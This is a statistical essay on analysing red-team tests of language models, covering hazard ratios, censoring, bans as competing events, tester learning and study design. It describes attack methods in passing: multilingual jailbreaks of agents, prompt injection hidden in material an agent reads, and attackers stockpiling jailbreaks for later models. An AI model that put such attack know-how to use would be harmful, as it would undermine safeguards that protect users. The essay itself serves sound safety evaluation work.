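Misinformation prompts made up a third of the set at the start but only 5 of the 34 prompts left after five attempts, which explains part of the fall. If the 34 had broken at the overall rate of the first five attempts, about 15 would have broken in the next five attempts. Adjusting for the changed mix of categories lowers that estimate to between 11 and 12, but only 5 broke.

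Differences between prompts within a category could easily explain the rest. Suppose 54% of all the prompts had a 27% chance of success at every attempt and the other 46% could never succeed. Then 57% would be unbroken after five attempts and 48% after ten, which are Topol's figures. The hazard would fall from 15% at the first attempt to 2% at the tenth, even though each prompt's own chance stayed constant. Many other mixtures would fit equally well. The figures can't rule out a real change in each prompt's chance, but the design gives no reason to expect one.

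Topol also suggests that a model with a high but rapidly falling hazard may suit brief, monitored interactions. That advice seems backwards, because a falling hazard means that the first few attempts carry the most risk, and a brief interaction consists of those attempts. Of the 31 prompts that broke Phi-3 Mini, 26 succeeded within five tries.

Topol stopped testing each prompt at its first success. If he had sent all 60 prompts ten times regardless, he could have checked whether each prompt's chance of success stays constant by comparing the success rate at the first attempt with the rate at the tenth. If the chance is constant, the two rates would differ only by luck, because both cover the same 60 prompts.

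### How the spread of difficulty shapes the hazard

The hazard after many attempts depends mainly on how many targets are nearly unbreakable, a relationship that Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) derive in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*.

They start from the probability p that a model's reply to a given prompt is safe. If replies are independent, the prompt survives k of them with probability pᵏ. The survival curve is the average over prompts:

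S(k) = E[pᵏ].

Suppose the chance of an unsafe reply, 1 − p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. The average of p^k is then 1/(k + 1), and the hazard at attempt k is also 1/(k + 1). The hazard falls from one half at the first attempt to about 9% at the tenth and 1% at the ninety-ninth, even though each prompt's own chance stays fixed.

The general result concerns the safest prompts. If p can come as close as e^(−μ) but no closer to 1, and the share of prompts within a small distance ε of that limit shrinks like ε^ν, then for large k

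S(k) ≈ C × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν),

where C is a constant. It follows that the hazard is roughly μ + ν/k. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the hazard keeps falling towards zero. If even the safest prompt has some minimum risk, the hazard levels off near that minimum.

Both patterns appear in the experiments, which covered open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. With no attack, Llama 3.2 3B was almost certain to answer most prompts safely. Under one attack, the upper limit of p dropped to about 0.9, so even the safest prompts failed about once in ten replies. The share of prompts that had not yet failed therefore fell much faster than with no attack.

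A filter that halves every prompt's risk changes C, but when μ is zero it leaves ν/k the same, so the hazards in the two arms converge and their ratio approaches 1. In the example with evenly spread chances, a filter that halves all of them gives a hazard ratio of 0.50 at attempt one, 0.92 at attempt five and 0.995 at attempt ten. A researcher looking only at the hazards would conclude that the filter had stopped working, even though 18% of prompts are unbroken after ten attempts with the filter, compared with 9% without it.

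*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes part of this account, attributing the exponential decline that Halder and colleagues found to the limited number of prompts. Any finite set contains a hardest prompt, and once almost all the others have broken, the curve follows that prompt's constant risk. In the paper's run of 10,000 variations per prompt, the decline became exponential at around 1,000 variations. The disagreement matters when extrapolating a curve to very large budgets. Both papers, however, attribute the curve's shape to differences between prompts, not to changes in the model under attack.

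### Separating the two explanations with repeated runs

Analysts of AI agents face the same ambiguity. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, records how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, but on long tasks it falls less steeply than a constant risk of failure per minute would predict. Some analysts concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works through a task.

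Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't support this conclusion, because if tasks differ in difficulty, a curve of this shape can come from hazards that are falling, constant or rising within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases. Zhao writes the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−Z(t/s)ᵃ), where Z is the task's difficulty, s sets the time scale, and a is above 1 for a rising hazard and below 1 for a falling one. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵃ), which equals the chance of succeeding once on a task 2^(1/a) times as long. Succeeding in both runs of a ten-minute task is therefore as likely as succeeding once on a task of twenty minutes if the hazard is constant, about fourteen minutes if a is 2, and forty minutes if a is one half.

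None of the main analyses of METR's data showed a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The main analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The method also assumes that a ten-minute task behaves like the first ten minutes of a longer one, which Zhao says these data cannot verify.

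Red-teamers don't need that last assumption, because they watch the same target from the first attempt to the last. They can compare the share of targets that survive two separate runs of five attempts with the share that survive a single run of ten. If each target's risk is constant, the shares are equal. In the halving example without the filter, 45% of targets survive one run of five, and 34% survive either two runs of five or one run of ten. If more targets survive the run of ten than survive both short runs, risk must be falling within at least some targets, for instance because a model refuses more often as a conversation goes on, and if fewer do, risk must be rising within at least some.

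The comparison requires the two short runs to be independent for a given target. An automated attacker can restart with a new random seed and no memory of the first run. A human tester would remember the first run, so a second tester would have to do the other one.

### Hazard ratios by attack language

Running the same targets under every condition also makes hazard ratios easier to interpret. Talokar and colleagues did this when they used STING to compare attack languages. They used the same harmful behaviours and English attack plans for all seven languages, and estimated how each language changed the hazard per plan relative to English.

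These are the 95% intervals for the hazard ratios. A value above 1 means that the agent broke more readily than in English.

| Attack language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
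| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, while chance alone would produce about one such interval. With a strict correction for 18 comparisons, only Telugu for Qwen3-Next and Urdu for Gemini 3 Flash would remain significant. These two results point in opposite directions, so there is no sign that less widely used languages are generally more dangerous.

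The researchers stratified the Cox model by intent, meaning the harmful behaviour the attacker wanted. Each intent has its own baseline hazard, which can take any shape, and only the language effects are shared across intents. The model therefore never compares an easy intent in Telugu with a hard one in English.

Stratification deals with the selection problem most completely when each stratum contains one target tested in two versions. The comparison for that target ends as soon as either version breaks, so it depends only on which broke first. Soft targets can't build up in one arm, because each target is compared only with itself. If one version has half the hazard of the other and ties are rare, it breaks first in about a third of the pairs, whether the targets are soft or hard.

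STING's strata are larger than that, because each intent has four prompt variants, which can differ in difficulty. If the easier variants break sooner in Urdu than in English, the remaining English runs for that intent will include more easy variants than the remaining Urdu runs, and the ratio will drift as in the halving example. The drift should be much smaller than in an unstratified comparison, because variants of one intent probably differ less in difficulty than separate intents do.

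The model also assumes that a language multiplies the hazard by the same amount for every intent and plan. If Urdu helps the attacker with fraud but not with harassment, the ratio is an average of the two effects, and its interval may be too narrow to cover other kinds of request.

Stratification also doesn't change what the study counts as a failure. Qwen3-Next's low ratio in Telugu suggests that the language makes it safer, but its AgentHarm score in Telugu was among its two highest across the seven languages. The researchers read the conversations and found that the agent often called the requested tools but handled them imperfectly in other languages, so the output didn't complete the plan and STING recorded no jailbreak. The low ratio therefore seems to reflect botched attempts at harmful tasks more than refusals. Judge errors are a less likely explanation, since human checks across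 all seven languages found that at least 98% of the refusals and completed steps the judges flagged were real, and that the judges missed at most 7%.

### Is the overall ratio a causal effect?

Medical statisticians have argued about hazard ratios since 2010, when the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán published the commentary "The Hazards of Hazard Ratios". They disagree partly about whether a single hazard ratio from a randomised trial measures a causal effect at all.

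If the hazards really are proportional, both sides accept that it does. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, are among the critics, but they show that in this case

hazard ratio = log S₁(k) / log S₀(k),

where S₁ and S₀ are the survival curves with and without the treatment. If 25% of targets would be unbroken without a safeguard and 50% with it, the ratio is 0.5. Both curves describe the whole randomised population, so nobody has been selected. (The formula is exact when time is continuous and approximate when it comes in separate attempts.) The critics' complaint is that a ratio of logarithms means little to most readers, who interpret the number as a change in each patient's risk instead.

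Ying and Xu (2023), in *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio*, argue that even the hazard ratio at a particular time is causal. They concede that it doesn't meet Donald Rubin's well-known definition of a causal effect, which requires comparing the same set of people under both treatments. But Hernán's own textbook with James Robins defines a population effect as any contrast between the distributions of outcomes under two treatments, and gives hazards as an example. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, cite the same textbook to make the same point.

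On that definition, the ratio of 1.04 at attempt eight has a causal meaning. If every target had the filter, the targets still unbroken would fail at attempt eight 1.04 times as often as the targets still unbroken if none had it. Ying and Xu also deny that there is any selection bias, because the survivors in each arm are representative of everyone who would survive under that arm's treatment. That is correct, but it doesn't make the survivors of one treatment similar to the survivors of the other. A developer who used the 1.04 to judge whether the filter still protects a given target at attempt eight would get the wrong answer.

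The defence of a single overall ratio is weaker when hazards aren't proportional. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the Cox estimate is then a weighted average whose true value depends on when observation stops, as with the 0.55 and 0.69 in the halving example. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, count this as one of three separate concerns, along with selection and non-collapsibility. Non-collapsibility means that the ratio for a whole population can differ from the ratio within every subgroup, even when the subgroups all have the same ratio and the arms were balanced at the start. In the halving example, the overall ratio is 0.69 even though the ratio is 0.5 for both soft and hard targets.

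### Does a changing ratio show a changing effect?

Hernán's main example was a Women's Health Initiative trial that randomly assigned about 16,600 women to combined hormone therapy or a placebo. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.24 overall, but it was 1.81 in the first year and about 0.70 after six years. The therapy therefore seems to harm the heart at first and protect it later. Hernán argued that the same figures could also arise if the therapy caused early heart disease in the most susceptible women, leaving a less susceptible group in the treatment arm.

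Martinussen and colleagues showed that this can happen with simulated data on 20,000 people who differed in an unmeasured risk factor. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.51 up to a chosen time and 1.03 afterwards, which suggests that the treatment stopped working. But among people with the same level of risk, the treatment reduced the hazard throughout, with a ratio between 0.33 and 0.80. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* gives the general reason, which is that even risk factors unrelated to treatment at the start become dependent on it among survivors.

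A constant ratio also does not prove that the effect is constant. If targets differ in difficulty and the observed ratio stays at 0.5, the ratio for individual targets is often falling over time, but selection hides the improvement.

Martinussen and colleagues describe a "causal hazard ratio" that would avoid the problem. It compares the hazards only among people who would have survived so far under either treatment. Assuming that the treatment never brings anyone's failure forward, they show that

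observed ratio = causal ratio × [π + R(1 − π)].

Here π is the share of treated survivors that would also have survived without treatment, and R is the hazard under treatment of the survivors that the treatment saved, divided by that of the other survivors. In the halving example, π at attempt eight is 0.39/0.54, or 72%. For a causal ratio of 0.5 to appear as 1.04, R must be about 4.9, so the targets that the filter saved must be about five times as easy to break as the other survivors. This is plausible when soft targets are ten times as easy to break as hard ones.

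Nobody can estimate R from a single test, because that would require each target's outcome in both arms. Ying and Xu object that the causal ratio is therefore useless as a main result. The assumption is also doubtful for language models, since a target can by chance fail earlier with a filter than without it. The formula is still useful for checking how strong selection would have to be to explain a result.

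Ying and Xu advise looking at the whole sequence of ratios together with the survival curves. Their example is organ transplants, which raise the risk of death just after surgery and lower it later. If the surgery had merely killed the weakest patients early, the survival curve for transplant patients would stay below the curve for patients without a transplant. The curves cross, so the later benefit must be real.

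That check works when a treatment is harmful at first and the survival curves cross. If a safeguard helps from the start, the curves don't cross, whether its effect is constant or fades. In the halving example, the filter's curve is higher throughout, which correctly shows that the filter helps but not whether it still helps at attempt eight.

### How large is the distortion in practice?

Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, tested whether selection could explain the Women's Health Initiative figures. They simulated trials that matched the original in size and in its 335 heart-disease events, with a true hazard ratio of 1.81 throughout. Some of the simulated women carried a hidden trait that multiplied their risk by 25. The overall ratio was as low as 1.24 in only one of 6,000 such trials, and the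 last ratio was as low as 0.70 in none. A few trials with an even more extreme spread of risk produced values that low.

Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain Hernán's main example. The authors suggest another explanation, that 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them during the trial, but they don't think this explains the whole decline. The apparent protection may also be partly chance, since the 95% interval for the late ratio ran from 0.42 to 1.14.

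In their other simulations, the bias from selection depended on how strongly a hidden trait affected risk and how common events were. When the true hazard ratio was 2, half the participants carried a trait that multiplied risk by ten, and 57% of participants had an event, the overall estimate was about 1.5 and the estimate for the tenth year was about 1.2. When the trait multiplied risk by five or less, the overall estimate was less than 20% too small on the log scale. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, the bias in any year was at most 18% on that scale, even if the trait multiplied risk by ten. Abrahamowicz and colleagues conclude that concerns about hazard ratios "may be overstated".

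Evidence from real trials is consistent with this. In *Uncovering hidden influences*, Strobel (2025) examined patient data from 27 large randomised trials. She refitted the Cox model while removing patients step by step, and checked whether recorded traits left out of the model became unbalanced. She found no evidence of selection bias in any of the trials, which she attributes to small treatment effects and to strict entry criteria that made the patients similar. Her balance check covers only recorded traits, but a large hidden effect in all 27 trials seems unlikely.

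None of these reasons for reassurance carries over well to red-teaming. Harmful prompts often differ in risk far more than patients in a trial do, since some succeed on the first try and others never succeed. Researchers choose benchmarks to cover a wide range of behaviour, whereas strict entry criteria make the patients in a trial more alike. A good safeguard may cut the risk tenfold, which few drugs do. Failures are also common in red-teaming. STING broke between 29% and 85% of its English prompts, depending on the model. The simulation in which half the participants have a trait that changes their risk tenfold is nearly the same as the halving example, and its spread of risk is modest by red-teaming standards.

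The distortion is small when few targets break, because the survivors are still nearly the full randomised set. But having few failures also makes it hard to estimate how risk changes over time. Topol broke Qwen 3 on only 4 of 60 prompts, too few to estimate a hazard at any single attempt, let alone a hazard ratio between two arms.

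## Attacks that end early and testers who learn

A red-team attack can end before the target fails because the budget runs out, the tester gives up, a filter closes the conversation, or the service bans the attacker's account. A safeguard can make any of the last three more common, so how the analyst handles them can determine the result of a comparison between targets with and without the safeguard.

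Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, give a rule for when such an ending counts as censoring. An event is censoring if it hides the outcome the study is meant to measure. If the study measures how many targets break while bans are in force, a permanent ban is a competing event rather than censoring, because it makes it impossible for that attacker to break that target. If the study measures how many targets would break if nobody were banned, the same ban is censoring, because it hides whether the attacker would have broken the target.

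An attack that runs out of budget is censored, which doesn't bias the results if the tester fixed the budget for each target in advance. Censoring can bias them when one budget covers a whole list of requests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, testers may attack requests in any order and look for the easiest first. The hardest requests then get whatever time is left, so the requests that run out of time are harder than the rest. Giving each tester the requests in random order would stop difficulty from determining which requests get the leftover time.

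When a filter closes a conversation, the effect on the test depends on the target. If the target is a prompt and the tester can open a new conversation, the closure ends only one attempt. If the target is the conversation itself, the closure is a competing event, like a permanent ban, because nobody can continue the attack.

### Testers who give up

Red-teaming is tiring. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants attacked language models in 45-minute sessions, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. Participants rated effort highest of six kinds of workload. Longer tests give people more time to lose patience, and according to the safety case, testers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks.

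Testers are more likely to quit on targets that look hopeless, which biases the results in a way that quitting at random would not. In a hypothetical trial, each arm has 1,000 targets, half of them soft (a 40% chance of breaking at each attempt) and half hard (4%). The safeguard doesn't change these chances, but it makes the service tedious to use, and after attempt three the testers in the safeguard arm abandon three quarters of the unbroken hard targets. Nobody quits in the other arm, where 66.5% of targets break within ten attempts.

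| Treatment of the 332 abandoned targets | Estimated share broken with the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.1% |
| Treat them as censored (Kaplan–Meier) | 78.3% |
| Count them as unbroken | 58.2% |
| True share if nobody had quit | 66.5% |

A safeguard that does nothing looks harmful by the first two methods and helpful by the third. Without more information, the analyst can say only that the true share is between 58% (if none of the abandoned targets would have broken) and 91% (if all would have).

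### Weighting for the targets that testers abandon

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is wrong because, after attempt three, 111 hard targets have to stand in for 442. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights restore the right proportions. They work like the weights for a tester who decides by lottery which targets to continue with, except that nobody sets the probability that a person quits. The analyst has to estimate it:

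1. Before each attempt, record whatever might predict both quitting and breaking, such as the prompt's topic, the refusals so far and the tester's experience.
2. In each arm separately, estimate the probability that a tester with a given record continues.
3. Weight each target still under attack as in the lottery, by one divided by the product of these probabilities so far.
4. Calculate the Kaplan–Meier curve from the weighted counts.

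Suppose all the hard targets in the example concern one topic. The testers continued with every soft target and a quarter of the hard ones, so each soft target has a weight of 1 and each hard target a weight of 4. After ten attempts, 3 soft and 83 hard targets are still under attack and unbroken. The weighted count of unbroken targets is 3 + 4 × 83 = 335 out of 1,000, so the estimated share broken is 66.5%, which matches the true share.

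This works only if the targets that testers drop are as hard to break as those they keep with the same record in the same arm. Young and colleagues call this exchangeability. If testers drop targets because of hunches they didn't log, the weights won't correct for it, and no one can detect the error from the data. Asking testers to rate how likely each target is to break after every attempt would record some of those hunches.

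As in the lottery, some testers must also continue whatever the record looks like, a condition called positivity.

### When a ban ends the attack

Bans need a different treatment, because they can be part of what the safeguard is for. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of breaking the target. The safeguard leaves that chance unchanged but bans the attacker on 20% of attempts, so an attempt breaks the target, draws a ban or does neither. For 1,000 targets with the safeguard, the expected results are:

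| Attempt | Still under attack | Broken | Banned | Share broken so far | Share broken if bans count as censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 700 | 70 | 140 | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 490 | 49 | 98 | 22% | 27% |
| 5 | 240 | 24 | 48 | 28% | 41% |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 32% | 65% |

The cause-specific hazard is the chance of one kind of event at a given attempt, among targets still under attack. With the safeguard, the hazard is 10% for breaks at every attempt (100/1,000 at the first, 70/700 at the second) and 20% for bans. Without the safeguard, it is 10% for breaks and zero for bans.

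An analyst who treats bans as censoring uses only the first hazard. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share broken by attempt ten is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, in both arms, so the safeguard looks useless.

The cumulative incidence is the share of all targets that have actually broken by attempt k. It uses both hazards, because a target can break at attempt j only if nothing has ended the attack before then. If b(j) is the hazard of a break and U(j) is the share of targets still under attack after attempt j, the cumulative incidence is

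U(0) × b(1) + U(1) × b(2) + … + U(k − 1) × b(k).

In the example, each attempt multiplies U by 0.7, so the sum is 0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹), or 32%. Without the safeguard it is 65%. The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates the same sum when some targets are also censored.

Both comparisons are meaningful. The equal figures of 65% describe what would happen if nobody were banned. Young and colleagues call a difference between such figures a direct effect. The drop from 65% to 32% is the total effect, which includes the breaks that bans prevent.

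Estimating the total effect requires weaker assumptions than estimating the direct effect. If the researcher randomised the targets and followed them all to the end, counting the broken targets in each arm is enough. Estimating the direct effect also requires assuming that banned attackers would have done as well as other attackers with the same recorded characteristics. That assumption is doubtful if careless attackers draw most of the bans, because the attackers who remain are then more skilled than average. Treating bans as censoring then overstates how many targets would break without bans.

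### Whether a banned attacker can return

A permanent ban stops an attack only if the attacker can't open another account. If half of banned attackers return immediately, only 10% of attempts end in a ban that stops the attack, and 45% of targets break by attempt ten. If all of them return, the share of targets that break by attempt ten goes back to 65%.

The safeguard can still be worth having in that last case because it slows the attacker down. With no limit on attempts, an attacker would be banned twice on average before breaking a target (0.2/0.1). If each new account takes three hours to set up, the safeguard adds six hours to the average attack without adding any attempts.

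The safety case proposes a test along these lines. Its imagined developer checks users' identities, which makes it hard for a banned user to open a new account. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban anyone. Testers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a penalty to their recorded time so that testers still have a reason to avoid bans. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check, and the developer sets the penalty based on that time.

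This method keeps testers working, and the developer needs to measure the penalty only once for a given identity check. Multiplying the number of bans by an average penalty assumes that attackers who are banned often open new accounts about as fast as anyone else. The method also treats every ban as a delay, though some real attackers would give up instead. The safety case accounts for them later by estimating how much time attackers are willing to spend.

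### How large the error is in clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same choice when they count side effects, because a patient who dies can't have one later. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises a project that compared the usual methods on 186 types of side effect in 17 randomised trials, using the Aalen–Johansen estimate as the standard.

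Treating competing events as censoring gave risks that were about 1.2 times the standard estimate on average, and up to five times as high. The other common method divides the number of patients with a recorded side effect by the total number of patients. Its estimates were close to the standard on average, but some were as low as a third of it because the method doesn't account for patients whose follow-up ended early.

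In the ban example, treating bans as censoring doubles the estimated risk, a much larger error than the average in these trials. Bans are twice as common as breaks in that example, and the SAVVY team found that the size of the error depended mainly on how much censoring and how many competing events a trial had. A red-team test with frequent bans could therefore easily have a larger error than a typical drug trial.

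The errors in the two arms often didn't cancel when the analyst divided one risk by the other. The researchers sorted each comparison into one of four grades, from no effect to a major one. Treating competing events as censoring changed the grade in 40 of 155 comparisons, and in 32 of those it made the effect look smaller. Eight effects went from major to none. Using the simple proportion changed the grade in 17 of 156 comparisons.

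These differences are measured against another estimate rather than a known truth, and the companies chose which trials to submit. The standard also covers only total effects. In red-teaming, if every target has the same budget, no tester quits and bans are final, nothing is censored before the budget ends. The share of targets broken is then the cumulative incidence, so the analyst doesn't need a special estimator for total effects.

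### A safeguard that both refuses and bans

Many safeguards both make attacks harder and ban attackers. A developer may want to know how much each part contributes, for example because bans sometimes affect innocent users. Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, propose splitting a treatment into two components, one that acts on the event of interest and one that acts on the competing event. They imagine a trial with four arms, one for each combination of the two components being present or absent.

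Suppose the refusals halve the chance of a break at each attempt, from 10% to 5%, and the bans again end 20% of attempts. The shares of targets broken by attempt ten are:

| | No bans | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| No extra refusals | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| Extra refusals | 40.1% | 18.9% |

Refusals and bans together prevent breaks on 46.2% of targets. If the developer adds refusals first, they account for 25.0 percentage points and bans for 21.2. If the developer adds bans first, they account for 32.7 points and refusals for 13.5. No single split is correct, because a ban may already protect a target that refusals would have protected.

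In medicine, researchers usually have data only from the top-left and bottom-right cells. Stensrud and colleagues show how to estimate the other two by combining the hazard of the main event from one arm with the hazard of the competing event from the other. To estimate the result of refusals without bans, for example, the analyst uses the 5% hazard of a break from the arm with the safeguard and the zero hazard of a ban from the arm without it, which gives 40.1%.

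They applied this to a prostate cancer trial in which an oestrogen drug seemed to lower deaths from the cancer but may have raised deaths from heart disease. Some patients might have avoided dying of cancer only because they died of something else first. With the weighted version, the three-year risk of dying from cancer was 23% on placebo, 17% on the drug, and 18% on an imagined drug that did not affect other deaths. The extra deaths from other causes therefore explained only about one percentage point of the reduction. With about 125 patients in each arm, all three estimates were imprecise.

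The method requires that, among targets still under attack, each component does not affect the other event's hazard. Both parts of this condition could fail for a language model. Testers who know about the bans may write more cautiously, which changes their chance of a break. If the service bans people for collecting refusals, extra refusals will also lead to more bans. Unmeasured tester skill is another problem, since skilled testers probably break more targets and draw fewer bans.

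A developer can usually switch off bans and leave the refusals on, whereas nobody can simply remove the heart risk from an existing drug. A red-teamer can then run all four arms and measure the four percentages directly, without any of these assumptions.

### Testers who carry what they learn

Comparing two randomised arms also assumes that a target's result doesn't depend on which version of the model another target was assigned to. Statisticians call violations of this assumption "interference". Automated attacks can avoid it by starting each run afresh, but human testers remember what worked and can carry it over to later targets.

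Testers can also pass findings to each other. If the two arms share a chat channel and someone posts a universal jailbreak, testers may break both versions on the same afternoon, and the test will show little difference between them. The developer can also cause interference. In the safety case, the developer retrains the models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If both arms receive those updates, one tester's success makes another tester's target harder to break.

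*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports one of the few randomised experiments with human red-teamers. Forty testers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings for how much computing the model does before it answers. The testers didn't know which setting they faced. The researchers randomised the order of the settings and rotated testers between batches. The testers had to find 20 successful prompts at each setting, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four.

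| Computing level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The last row shows that between a fifth and a third of old prompts worked on a setting they weren't written for, so a tester could gain by reusing them. If every tester had started at level 1 and worked upwards, they would have reached the higher levels with a stock of promising prompts.

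The rise from 11.0 to 22.6 attempts suggests that more computation made the model harder to break, but it rests on only 20 successes at each level. If every attempt at a given level had the same independent chance of success, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.1 to 3.7. The three middle levels are indistinguishable. The averages may also leave out attempts on ideas that the testers abandoned, in which case they cover only successful attacks.

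*Render Before Reading* (2026) used a looser design to test a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The defence shows the agent this material as an image instead of text. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking the agent and could choose text or image for each attempt. They could refine an attack on one version and finish it on the other, so the hours can't be split accurately between the two.

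The study did separate the two cases for its automated attacks, by comparing attacks developed on text and then shown as images with attacks developed on images from the start. The researchers could make the same comparison for human testers if they logged whether each attack began as text or as an image.

### Separate testers, random order or whole teams

The cleanest remedy is to give each tester only one version. Skill gained on one version then can't affect results on the other, but differences in ability between testers add noise, and these can be large. The 405 people invited to the red-teaming programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* ranged from newcomers to full-time bug hunters, and some never took part. Randomising within levels of experience can reduce the noise, but with seven experts, as in *Render Before Reading*, one version would still get only three testers.

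If every tester attacks both versions, differences in ability cancel out, but the order matters. Suppose two versions are equally strong, and each tester needs 20 attempts to break the first one they attack and 10 to break the second, having learned from the first. If everyone attacks the old version first, the new one looks half as strong. Randomising the order gives both versions an average of 15 attempts.

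*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) randomized the order of conditions in a study of people working with a language model to spot phishing. Half the participants worked alone first and half worked with the model first, so the researchers could check whether the model's help changed later unaided work. For a harder task, detecting network intrusions, they used one fixed order to limit fatigue, so the effects of learning and of the model's help can't be separated.

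Randomizing the order in which testers attack two models removes the bias from learning only if practice on each model helps equally with the other. Suppose a filtered model takes 40 attempts and an unfiltered one takes 10. A tester who has beaten the filter needs only 2 attempts on the unfiltered model, but practice on the unfiltered model doesn't help against the filter. With random order, the averages are 40 and 6, so the filter seems to multiply the attacker's work by almost seven instead of four. Comparing only the first model each tester attacks gives the correct 40 and 10, but discards half the data.

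Neither design stops testers from talking to each other. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that ranged from live events in a shared room to people working alone at different times. Findings spread more easily at the live events. The remedy is cluster assignment, which puts all members of a team in the same arm. It also suits the real threat, since attackers share methods too.

Randomising whole teams gives fewer independent results. With teams of m people and a correlation ρ between teammates' results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Forty testers in teams of five, with a correlation of 0.3, give about as much information as 18 working alone. Eight teams are also very few to randomise, because there are only 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four. Even if every team with the safeguard took longer than every team without it, the two-sided p-value would be 2/70,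 or about 3%.

If only a few experts are available, it is probably best to have each one test the versions in random order, and also to analyse separately the results from the version each expert tested first. In a large public programme, it is better to assign different testers to each version, or different teams if testers will talk to each other anyway.

### Attackers who wait

All of these designs assume that a tester uses an attack as soon as it is ready, but real attackers may wait. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix, while saving it for a more capable model could make it more valuable.

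The post gives a simple model of this choice. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, after which there is an even chance that it no longer works. Its value if it still works rises by one unit every τ months, the time in which AI capabilities double. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

which is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. With the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, waiting pays whenever the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of a year, the best delay is 13 months, and it nearly doubles the expected value.

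This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that attackers wait. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks, as others do with software flaws. An attacker who needs money this month won't wait a year, however. The author also acknowledges that the value of misuse might level off instead of rising steadily.

If some attackers wait, the first known attack on a deployed model comes later than the first moment someone could have broken it. In that case, a year without a public jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety than a year of paid testing in which nobody succeeded.

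The delay can also depend on the safeguard. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak two months after a model's release. If the jailbreak's half-life is a year, the attacker waits until month 15. If the developer repairs flaws faster and cuts the half-life to three months, waiting is no longer worthwhile, and the attack comes in month 2. Anyone judging by the date of the first attack would conclude that faster repairs had made the model weaker.

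## Estimators and reporting that preserve the randomised comparison

Random assignment balances the two arms across all assigned targets, so a fair comparison has to give every target a value, including those that never break. The table shows three ways to do this, using the earlier example of soft and hard targets with 1,000 targets per arm and a budget of ten attempts. Subscript 1 denotes the arm with the safeguard, and 0 the arm without it.

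| Comparison | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share unbroken at the budget | S₁(K) − S₀(K) | 33 percentage points |
| Restricted mean | M₁(K) − M₀(K) | 1.74 attempts |
| Ranks | P(T₁ > T₀) + ½ × P(tie) | 62% |

All three assume that the researcher fixed K in advance, that targets don't influence each other, that the judge is equally accurate in both arms, and that testing continues until each target breaks or reaches K. If some targets leave early, the analyst first has to estimate the survival curves with the Kaplan–Meier formula or with censoring weights.

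### The unbroken share and the restricted mean

The difference in S(K) is the additional share of targets that withstand an attack of K attempts. Here it is about 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 29 to 36. It depends on K, and would be 20 points with five attempts and 50 points with fifty. A researcher who chooses K after seeing the curves can pick the value at which they are furthest apart, so researchers should put their choice of K in writing before the test starts.

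The difference in S(K) also does not reflect delays within the budget. If a safeguard postpones every break by three attempts and all the breaks still come before K, the difference is zero. In the same case, the restricted mean would rise by three attempts if every target broke.

The difference in restricted means is the area between the two survival curves:

M₁(K) − M₀(K) = [S₁(0) − S₀(0)] + [S₁(1) − S₀(1)] + … + [S₁(K − 1) − S₀(K − 1)].

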